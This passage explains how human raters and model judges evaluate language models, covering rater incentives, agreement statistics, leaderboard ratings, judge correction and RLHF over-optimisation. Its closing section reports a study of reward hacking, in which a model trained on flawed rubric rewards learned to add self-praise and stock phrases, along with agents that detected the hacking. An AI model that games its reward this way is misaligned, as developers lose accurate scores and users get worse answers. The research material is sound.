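Paying raters per answer discourages checking. If a company pays 50p per answer, a rater who skims for two minutes earns £15 an hour, and one who checks for five minutes earns £6. Paying by the hour removes this penalty, and a bonus for correct verdicts gives raters a reason to check. The company can calculate the bonus from items with known answers mixed in with the rest. It shouldn't pay raters for agreeing with the majority, because a rater who expects the others to like the fluent ibuprofen answer would then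 earn more by choosing it.

Items with known answers are also useful before rating begins. A warm-up might include a confident answer with a wrong dose, a clumsy answer that is right, and an invented reference, with an explanation after each verdict. Raters who keep missing the errors can get more training or easier work. Warm-ups also let raters do some of their learning before their ratings count, which matters because Jain and colleagues found that their raters improved with practice. The planted errors need to be about as subtle as real ones, though, or raters will learn to spot the test items and check everything else less carefully.

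### Help from an AI assistant

An AI assistant can point out possible flaws in an answer or gather evidence about it, leaving the verdict to the rater. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries, and the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues introduced CriticGPT, which looked for bugs in code. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT outperformed individual humans, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. The human-AI teams did, however, raise fewer imaginary problems than the model alone.

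Jain and colleagues used the second approach, and the combination was more accurate than either the people or the AI alone. Their AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when it was confident and sent the 280 least certain of the 1,918 sentences to people, who were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI.

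| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual crowd workers | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of crowd workers | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided people on its least certain cases | 89.3% |
| AI, with people on those cases who saw its evidence | 91.3% |

The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the result, so the gains may be slightly overstated. The reference labels also came from human raters, though better ones.

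Jain and colleagues tried ten versions of the assistant and found that the form of help made a large difference. Showing raters only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they followed it too readily. Once the raters had more practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and the versions that steered them towards a verdict made them less accurate. A developer who tests an assistant only once, on new raters, could easily keep using it after it has begun to make them less accurate.

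Shi and colleagues tested assistants on a wider range of safety tasks, such as spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. Their 416 raters answered 3,957 questions, and the most common verdict in each group of three counted as the group's answer. Unaided groups were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose tasks that AI models found hard, so these figures don't describe AI judges in general. In one test, an assistant based on Sonnet offered raters up to three possible answers, each with a short justification. Per 1,000 questions, the results were roughly as follows.

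| | Sonnet right (653) | Sonnet wrong (347) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Correct verdicts with help | 546 | 71 | 617 |

The total hardly changed, but the groups now corrected little more than half as many of Sonnet's errors as before. Those corrections are the main reason to keep people involved. The assistant listed its suggestions in random order and didn't show its confidence in them. Even so, when the suggestion with the highest confidence was wrong, raters seldom picked the right one. On one set of questions about deceptive models, they picked the right one in only 11% of such cases.

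This was a comparison between conditions, not a clean experiment, and Shi and colleagues don't claim that the assistant caused the whole drop. A second method, which broke the task into smaller questions, showed a similar drop. The AI had usually answered these questions already, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

Other studies are more encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested raters on 122 questions where the AI was unsure. Showing them two candidate answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and had no clear effect when it was wrong. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied how reviewers checked court rulings against people who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI assistant on every requirement. Reviewers who used the assistant did better than it did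 alone on most requirements and caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided reviewers had caught.

Part of the difference probably comes from what raters could check for themselves. Raters can inspect a quoted passage, but when they see a plausible answer with a plausible reason, they are mostly led to agree. It seems safest to show raters evidence without a verdict and to have them record their own view first, which earlier research cited by Jain and colleagues found can reduce over-reliance. Developers should also compare aided and unaided raters on items with known answers, and separately report the cases where the assistant was wrong, because an overall average would have hidden the problem in Shi and colleagues' data.

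Replacing the human with a second AI would not solve the problem. On a held-out part of the same data, Sonnet and Gemini shared mistakes with each other more often than either did with people. If the correct answer were chosen whenever either rater gave it, the AI pair would be right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78% to 79% for a person and an AI. Nobody has yet found a reliable way to get that gain from combining raters. Shi and colleagues tried 260 set-ups for deciding whose answer to use, and even with the best rule for each, the average result was slightly worse than always trusting the better of the two.

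### Raters who hand the task to a chatbot

Some raters paste the task into a chatbot on their own initiative and submit its answer, so the developer doesn't get the human opinion it paid for. If that chatbot is related to the model under test, the rating may also miss the same errors as that model.

The best-known measurements of how many crowd workers use chatbots come from Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts, then checked keystrokes and writing style for signs of chatbot use. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used one. A larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, put the rate at around 30% when workers were given no instructions about chatbots. Asking workers not to use them and making it harder to do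 so, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

Both studies concerned writing tasks. A chatbot saves raters less effort when they only have to click on a verdict, so they have less reason to use one. They have more reason when they must also justify the verdict, and chatbots have become far better at writing justifications since 2023. The rates in these studies are therefore a poor estimate of how many raters cheat today, but they are a reason to check one's own raters.

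Measures to stop raters from using chatbots can get in the way of honest work. For example, a ban on pasting would prevent raters from following the ibuprofen instructions, which ask them to paste in the sentence from the leaflet that they relied on. Raters could highlight the sentence on the rating page instead. Developers can also plant items on which popular chatbots give a recognisable wrong answer. One such mistake doesn't prove that a rater used a chatbot, since people make it too, but ten are reason to review that rater's work. Software meant to detect AI writing can be wrong, so its result alone shouldn't cost anyone their pay. Hourly pay and realistic deadlines remove some of the motive for using a chatbot. If raters are going to use one anyway, it may be better to provide it and log what it showed them.

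### Blind, independent judgments

Before rating begins, the organiser should remove model names from the answers and their files, along with phrases in which a model identifies itself. Some clues will usually remain, because removing every trace of style would also remove part of what raters may be judging. Once the raters have finished, the organiser can ask them which model they think wrote each answer. If they guess correctly well above chance, the organiser should treat their preferences between the models with suspicion.

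Some raters favour whichever answer they read first, so the order of the answers should vary at random, with each model appearing first about half the time. *Joules-to-GDP* balanced the positions this way for its automated judge. Repeating a few pairs later in reverse order shows which raters' choices change with the order.

Raters should then score answers alone, without seeing other people's ratings or an automated score. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people working this way scored 300 answers from a very small language model. Their scores agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.967. People easily agree on answers that are plainly bad, so other projects shouldn't expect agreement close to that.

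Raters who work separately can't copy one another, but they can still make the same mistakes. If five people were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. Jain and colleagues had 5.5 ratings per sentence on average, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. Some sentences evidently misled most of the people who read them, and adding more raters of the same kind would have helped little with those.

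The organiser should save each rater's verdict, confidence and reasons before any discussion begins. Suppose two crowd workers choose the fluent ibuprofen answer and a pharmacist chooses the hedged one. A majority vote would pick the wrong answer, and in a discussion the most confident person might prevail even if they were wrong. If the reasons are already written down, all three can go straight to the passage in the lisinopril leaflet that the pharmacist cited. The organiser then adds the agreed verdict in a new column beside the original three, so the record still shows that two of the three raters missed the interaction.

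## Turning ratings into a score with a known error

Once the raters have finished, the organiser turns their verdicts into a score, such as "model A wins 54% of the time". The score would have been different with other raters, other prompts or different luck, and readers need to know by how much.

### Agreement between raters

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers. Each accepts 80 of them, and they give the same verdict on 86. Some of that agreement is cheap. If both had accepted 80 answers at random without reading them, they would both have accepted about 64 (0.8 × 0.8 of the total) and both rejected about 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would have agreed on 68. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement from the actual agreement, then divides by the most that the raters could have gained over chance:

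kappa = (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa depends heavily on how often the raters accept answers. Agreement on 86 answers would have given a kappa of 0.72 if each rater had accepted 50, but only 0.22 if each had accepted 90. The HealthBench physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases and marked criteria as met 77% of the time. If they all marked at that rate, their kappa would be only about 0.36. The raw agreement and the acceptance rate are therefore worth publishing next to kappa.

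Basic kappa needs two raters who both judged every item, and it treats all disagreements alike. Most projects have many raters who each rate a fraction of the items, often on a scale where a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. Krippendorff's alpha suits these projects better because it works with any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count large disagreements more heavily than small ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the two raters above, it also comes to about 0.56.

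Neither number measures accuracy. The two raters both accepted 73 answers. If 15 of those were wrong but as fluent as the ibuprofen answer, both raters would have made the same 15 mistakes, and kappa would still be 0.56. Teaching raters to favour the same confident tone would raise kappa while making their verdicts worse. Only a comparison with reference labels can reveal errors the raters share.

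### From votes to rating points

Pairwise comparisons between two models give a win rate. When there are dozens of models, many pairs rarely meet, so organisers usually combine all the results with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each model a strength and assumes that A's chance of beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Leaderboards tend to put strengths on a logarithmic scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

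chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(B's rating − A's rating)/400</sup>)

A win rate of 54% means odds of 0.54 to 0.46, or about 1.17 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.17 is about 0.07, and multiplying by 400 gives a lead of about 28 points.

*Chatbot Arena* (2024) presents the best-known use of this model, a free website where users vote between answers from two anonymous language models. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes how the site fits the ratings with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each vote is a row that records which model was on the left, which was on the right and which won. The regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. Only the differences between strengths matter, since adding 100 points to every model's strength would leave each predicted win rate unchanged.

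The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one number per language model is enough. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. Real preferences don't have to follow this pattern. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) notes that preferences between texts can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. A language model that is good at medicine and poor at poetry gets a rating that depends on how many people asked for poems.

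### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose model A wins 216 of 400 comparisons against model B, or 54%. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of 0.54 × 0.46 / 400, or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 49% to 59%. In rating points, A could be anywhere from 6 points behind B to 62 points ahead, so we can't yet tell which model raters prefer.

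Miller (2024), of Anthropic, complains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that developers habitually print the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead is more than chance. He gives a formula for planning the number of items in advance, which for a win rate becomes:

comparisons needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.54 × 0.46 / 0.04² ≈ 1,220

The 1.96 limits to 5% the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance, known as the power, of detecting a real one. The 0.04 is the distance between 54% and an even 50%. With only 400 comparisons, the power would be about 36%, so an organiser would usually miss a real lead of this size. Detecting a smaller lead takes far more comparisons, about 4,900 for a lead of 52%.

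If raters score answers one at a time, both models should answer the same questions, and the organiser should analyse the difference in scores on each question. Models tend to do badly on the same questions, so taking the difference cancels much of the variation. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, this cuts the variance by a third, and about 970 questions are enough to detect a difference of three points.

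A model's answers also vary from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, warns that two evaluations of the same model can give scores that differ by more than the published gap between two models. Miller suggests collecting several answers per question and averaging their scores. He advises against lowering the model's randomness setting to steady the scores, because that changes the behaviour being tested and can make the average less precise.

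### Ratings that are not independent

The figure of 1,220 holds only if every comparison is a separate piece of evidence. But ten raters who compare the two ibuprofen answers are likely to miss the same error, so their votes provide less evidence about the models than ten votes on ten different prompts. One person's ratings also resemble each other, since a rater who likes bullet points will like them on every prompt.

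Statisticians use the design effect to calculate how much this overlap inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of ratings in each group, and r is the correlation between two ratings in the same group. If r is 0, the two ratings are independent, and if r is 1, the second adds no information. Suppose the 400 comparisons came from 40 prompts with ten raters each, and r is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 400 comparisons give as much information as about 108 independent ones. The interval around 54% widens to between 45% and 63%, and detecting the lead with ten raters per prompt would take about 4,500 comparisons.

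Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. If 20 raters make 20 comparisons each and r is only 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, which cuts the useful sample almost in half.

When Miller allowed for the grouping of questions, the standard error was 3.05 times as large on a test that asks many questions about each passage of text. It was 1.88 times as large on a maths test that repeats each problem in several languages, and only 1.1 times as large on another reading test. Because the correction can be negligible or decisive, organisers have to estimate it from their own data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If that is right, the true errors are roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the published ones.

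The cheapest way to reduce the error is to spend the budget on more prompts and more raters, with one or two ratings per prompt. Only a small subset of items needs several raters each, to calculate agreement (kappa or alpha). Organisers who estimate the confidence interval by resampling should draw whole prompts, with all their ratings, instead of single ratings. These methods don't correct for the inflated score a developer can get by submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the highest result.

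### Adjusting for length and formatting

A larger sample reduces random error but not bias. If raters like long answers, a wordy model will win more often however many people vote. The usual remedy is to add the difference in length between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry regression, which then estimates the effect of length separately from the strength of the model. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

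Li and colleagues adjusted Chatbot Arena's scores for length and formatting. They divided the difference in length between two answers by their combined length, so that 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short, and added terms for headings, bold text and lists. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

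*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar adjustment to a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a version of GPT-4 compares answers in place of people. Before the adjustment, one model's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Afterwards, the figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. A developer could try to game the adjustment by cutting short the answers to questions that the model handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues therefore limited how much the regression could attribute to length.

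Regression can only adjust for features that somebody has measured. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes adding emoji and positive or negative sentiment to the adjustment. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also controls for loading time. None of these terms would measure the unwarranted certainty of the fluent ibuprofen answer.

The adjustment can also remove real quality, because better answers are often longer. The hedged ibuprofen answer needs extra words to explain the risk to the kidneys. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compares win rates for GPT-4's answers under three different instructions:

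| Answers | Human raters | Model judge, unadjusted | Model judge, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Written for higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three rows, the adjustment moved the judge further from the human raters. That may be justified, because people may overrate length too, and a developer may want to correct for their bias. But the adjustment also removed the advantage of answers written to be better, which is harder to defend. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate length from a quality that tends to come with it, such as a worked explanation. A cleaner test would give raters short and long versions of the same content. Until someone runs that test for the task being scored, it seems best to publish the scores both with and without the adjustment.

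### Model judges

Model judges, such as the automated graders for HealthBench and GDPval, can rate every output cheaply. Researchers have tested how closely model judges' ratings match human ratings on many other tasks.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 models with human raters on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items. The paper used kappa for verdicts in categories and, for graded scores, Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the items. GPT-4o did best on average, with a kappa of 0.28 and a correlation of 0.50.

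Agreement varied widely around those averages. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on one test of whether answers followed instructions and 0.01 on judgments of medical safety. Models often responded to the medical items with an explanation instead of a verdict, and the researchers replaced unusable responses with random ones, which pushes agreement towards zero. On graded scores, all the models' ratings were closer to those of non-experts than to those of experts. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that non-experts and models both rely on surface features. They caution that a judge can agree with people because it shares their biases. The models are now old, so the averages are a poor guide to current judges, but the variation is a good reason to test a judge on the exact task it will be used for.

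To find out what the judges of that period rewarded, Feuer and colleagues asked four of them for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on style, correctness, safety, completeness and conciseness. Across the tested models, style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with overall scores, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.73 for safety. Good models tended to score well on several criteria at once, so this doesn't prove that the overall verdicts depended only on style.

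In their second experiment, they altered the top-scoring model's answers in several ways. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison isn't quite even, because sarcasm affects every sentence and the planted error only one. But a wrong fact can make an answer useless or dangerous, and a 13% drop doesn't reflect that.

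A judge model can score consistently and still be wrong, so running it twice and checking that the scores match, as developers sometimes do, doesn't establish that it is accurate. In the study of very short, weak answers in which nine people agreed almost perfectly, Tiwari also had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score each answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen on 92.3%. But their correlations with the human scores were only 0.275 and 0.340, and LLaMA's scores averaged 23 points too high on a 100-point scale. The two models also agreed with each other more than either did with people. This was one small study of weak judges, so the figures don't carry over to better ones.

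### Choosing which items people should label

Checking a judge requires human labels, and experts are expensive, so it helps to choose carefully which items they label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) proposes using other models to choose. The judge and several other models score every item. A program then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to their agreement on the full set. People label only that subset.

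On 15 sets of human ratings, this method reduced the average error in estimating a judge's reliability by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same precision. In one medical example, 25 labels were as useful as 50, which would save about $1,040 if experts cost $500 an hour and need five minutes per item. But the chosen subset beat a random one in only 53.8% of single trials, and most organisers will run only one. The gains were largest with very few labels, and with 50 they mostly disappeared on some measures.

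Unell and colleagues warn against confusing reliability, meaning how closely a judge's scores track people's scores, with accuracy. A judge that scored every answer 20 points too high could still rank the answers perfectly. Choosing which items to label also means that the labels are no longer a random sample, and the corrections below rely on having one.

### Correcting many machine ratings with a few human ones

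An inaccurate judge can still be useful if the organiser knows how inaccurate it is. Suppose a model judge accepts 66% of 10,000 answers. People then label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and accept 120. The judge accepts 108 (90%) of the 120 answers that people accepted and 24 (30%) of the 80 they rejected.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these error rates to illustrate a correction that epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The judge would accept 30% of the answers if none were right and 90% if all were right. It actually accepted 66%, which is 36 points into that 60-point range, so the corrected score is 36/60, or 60%.

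A second method, prediction-powered inference, is simpler. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) defines the estimate as the judge's average minus the average gap between the judge and people on the labelled sample. The judge accepted 132 of the 200 answers and people accepted 120, a gap of six points. Subtracting it from 66% gives 60% again. The two methods have different margins of error, however:

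| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 answers | 66% | 65% to 67% |
| People alone, 200 answers | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| Judge, corrected for its error rates | 60% | 51% to 69% |
| Judge, corrected by the average gap | 60% | 54% to 66% |

The uncorrected judge has the narrowest interval because that interval reflects only chance in which answers were sampled and ignores the judge's own errors. Correcting for the error rates gives a wider interval than using the 200 human labels alone, because dividing by 0.6 magnifies any error in measuring those rates. Lee and colleagues found the same on votes from Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough for this correction to beat human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. They also give an example in which about 200 labels bring the interval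 below ten points, but the judge in that example accepts 30% of answers, the share it would accept if every answer were wrong. Scores nearer the middle need more labels.

Subtracting the gap did better here, but it can also fail when there are few human labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that this correction sometimes does worse than using the human labels alone. Its software requires at least 15 labels to report corrected results, though 15 is far too few for a precise score.

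Lee and colleagues prefer their correction, despite its wider interval, because it still works when the share of right answers changes. If a new model gets 80% right and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge would accept 78% of its answers. Subtracting the old six-point gap would give 72%, while correcting for the error rates gives (78 − 30)/60, or 80%.

But the error rates may change too. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one set of human labels across different models for this reason. Suppose the new model is still right only 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are smoother, so the judge accepts 60% of them instead of 30%. The judge would again accept 78% of all its answers, and correcting for the old error rates would again give an estimate of 80% right. Training on the judge's scores could produce either this model or one that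 had improved, and nobody could tell which without fresh human labels on the new model's answers.

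## How models are trained on ratings, and when the gains stop

The real improvement a model gets from training on ratings depends on how good the ratings are and how far the training goes. The early gains are usually real, and experiments with a known "true" score show roughly where the real gains stop.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows how RLHF works in practice by describing how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages, which isn't the same as doing what a user asks. So about 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. RLHF then started from the resulting model.

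The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs per prompt from best to worst. Ranking nine outputs gives 36 pairwise comparisons, but these overlap, because each output appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it memorised its examples instead of learning what raters liked. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from each prompt together.

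The reward model is a language model altered to output a single number, r, instead of text. Training adjusts it to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first answer. This is the Bradley-Terry formula that leaderboards use, on a different scale. Suppose a rater preferred the hedged ibuprofen answer, and the reward model scores it 1.5 and the fluent one 0.5. The difference of 1 gives a predicted chance of 73% and a loss of 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the predicted chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31, so training would push the hedged answer's score up and the fluent one's down.

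InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose ratings they were trained on, and 69.6% of the choices made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models predicted a rater's choices about as well as another rater would have.

In the last step, a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. The quantity it raises includes a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

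r(answer) − β × ln(trained model's probability of the answer / starting model's probability of it)

Suppose training has made an answer eight times as likely as it was at the start. The logarithm of 8 is about 2.08, and multiplying it by an illustrative β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.21. The answer has to score at least 0.21 higher to offset that penalty. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers that raters have seen, where the reward model's predictions are most reliable.

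### What InstructGPT gained

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. Raters who hadn't contributed to the training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so it hadn't just learned the original raters' quirks. InstructGPT also seems to be more accurate. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT models made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

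GPT-3 was a weak baseline because nobody had trained it to follow instructions, and the ratings explain only part of the improvement over it. Training the model to imitate the contractors' answers was already enough to beat the well-prompted GPT-3, and RLHF then added a further gain. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on a test of truthfulness. Still, for these prompts and raters, training on people's answers and ratings helped more than making the model a hundred times larger, which is a strong argument for this kind of training.

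### Where the gains stop

Over-optimisation is hard to measure with people, because tracking the true quality of a model's outputs throughout training takes a huge number of ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", scores. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a language model's answers to score well with the smaller models. They compared the smaller model's score, the proxy, with the gold score to see whether the answers were really improving.

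They pushed in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, but choosing from more answers still moves the final output further from what the model would normally write. The KL divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the researchers used its square root, d, as their measure of distance. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and then fell. These curves fitted it well:

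best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

Here R is the gain in the gold score, a reflects how much the first steps help, and b reflects how quickly further optimisation does damage. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000. It then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted to those results afterwards.

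To see what the best-of-n curve implies, take invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.3. For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84, so d is 1.35, and the true gain is 1.35 × (1 − 0.3 × 1.35), or about 0.80. Other values of n give the following:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | True gain (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
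| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Four answers are enough to get most of the true gain, which peaks at about 43 answers. The proxy score rises throughout, roughly in proportion to d. Going from 16 answers to 1,000 would raise the proxy score by about 80% but lower the true gain by 18%, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think the answers were still improving.

Reinforcement learning has to move the model much further, as measured by d, to get the same effect as best-of-n, so d is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike.

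Gao and colleagues give two main reasons why a reward model's score can rise more than true quality does. The first is that the score is partly quality and partly error, so picking the highest-scoring answer favours answers whose errors raised their scores. If quality and error vary equally and both follow a bell curve, half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise makes the true gain smaller than it looks, but it can't make quality fall. The second reason is that outputs can move outside the range the reward model learned from, and quality can fall only when this happens. Suppose that in every pair the raters saw, the longer answer was also the better one. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, and strong optimisation will then find answers that are very long and no better. The researchers had seen trained models do this in other experiments.

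Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the damage came later. In the invented example, halving b to 0.15 would double the peak gain to 1.67, but reaching it would take about 180,000 answers per prompt. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while four times as many new ones helped substantially. A larger language model started with better answers and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

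At any given distance from the starting point, models trained with the penalty for moving away from it had no better gold scores than models trained without it. The penalty only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for length during training didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

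The experiment by Gao and colleagues used no human raters. It measured how far a reward model departs from the ratings it learned from, but not how well those ratings reflect the quality of the answers. It also did not test whether training on ratings teaches models to mislead people. The researchers caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

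### Training on rubric scores

Many developers now train on rubrics instead of comparisons. A model judge scores each output against a rubric, and that score replaces the reward model's prediction. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but the language model can still learn to raise the judge's score without improving its outputs.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by deliberately building a flaw into the reward. One judge scored each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, which gave the clean score. A second judge checked for a single irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and added a bonus of 0.5 if it found it. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on the combined score and recorded the two parts separately so they could see when the model began to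 exploit the bonus.

The researchers tried four features on each of two sets of prompts, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the combined score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off. They then tested the trained models on a benchmark of the same kind as the training prompts.

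| Training prompts | Feature that earned a bonus | Step at which hacking began | Later test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed three-part format | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing remarks | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain closing phrases | 91 | 44.4 |
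| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on the instruction test and 42.8 on HealthBench. So all three flawed rewards made it worse at following instructions. On HealthBench, two of them eliminated most of the gain from training, and rewarding self-praise left the model clearly worse than before training. But on a general benchmark with a model judge, some of the hacked models scored as well as before or better, possibly because that judge scored the same tricks highly.

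The model usually started using a trick sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers, because training rewarded both together. For example, a friendly closing remark often accompanies good medical advice, whereas self-praise was more common in poor answers. This pattern is plausible, but six runs are too few to establish it.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether anyone could detect the hacking from ordinary training records, without seeing the clean score. They built an AI agent that compared early and late answers, guessed at a trick, counted how often it appeared and narrowed down when it began to spread. The better version of this agent found hacking in all six runs and misdated its start by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, also found hacking in all six, with average errors of 33 to 70 steps depending on the model it used. A simpler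 monitor, which examined a few answers at each of 16 steps without comparing the steps, missed three of the six. Showing it the scores didn't help. All six runs contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure false alarms.

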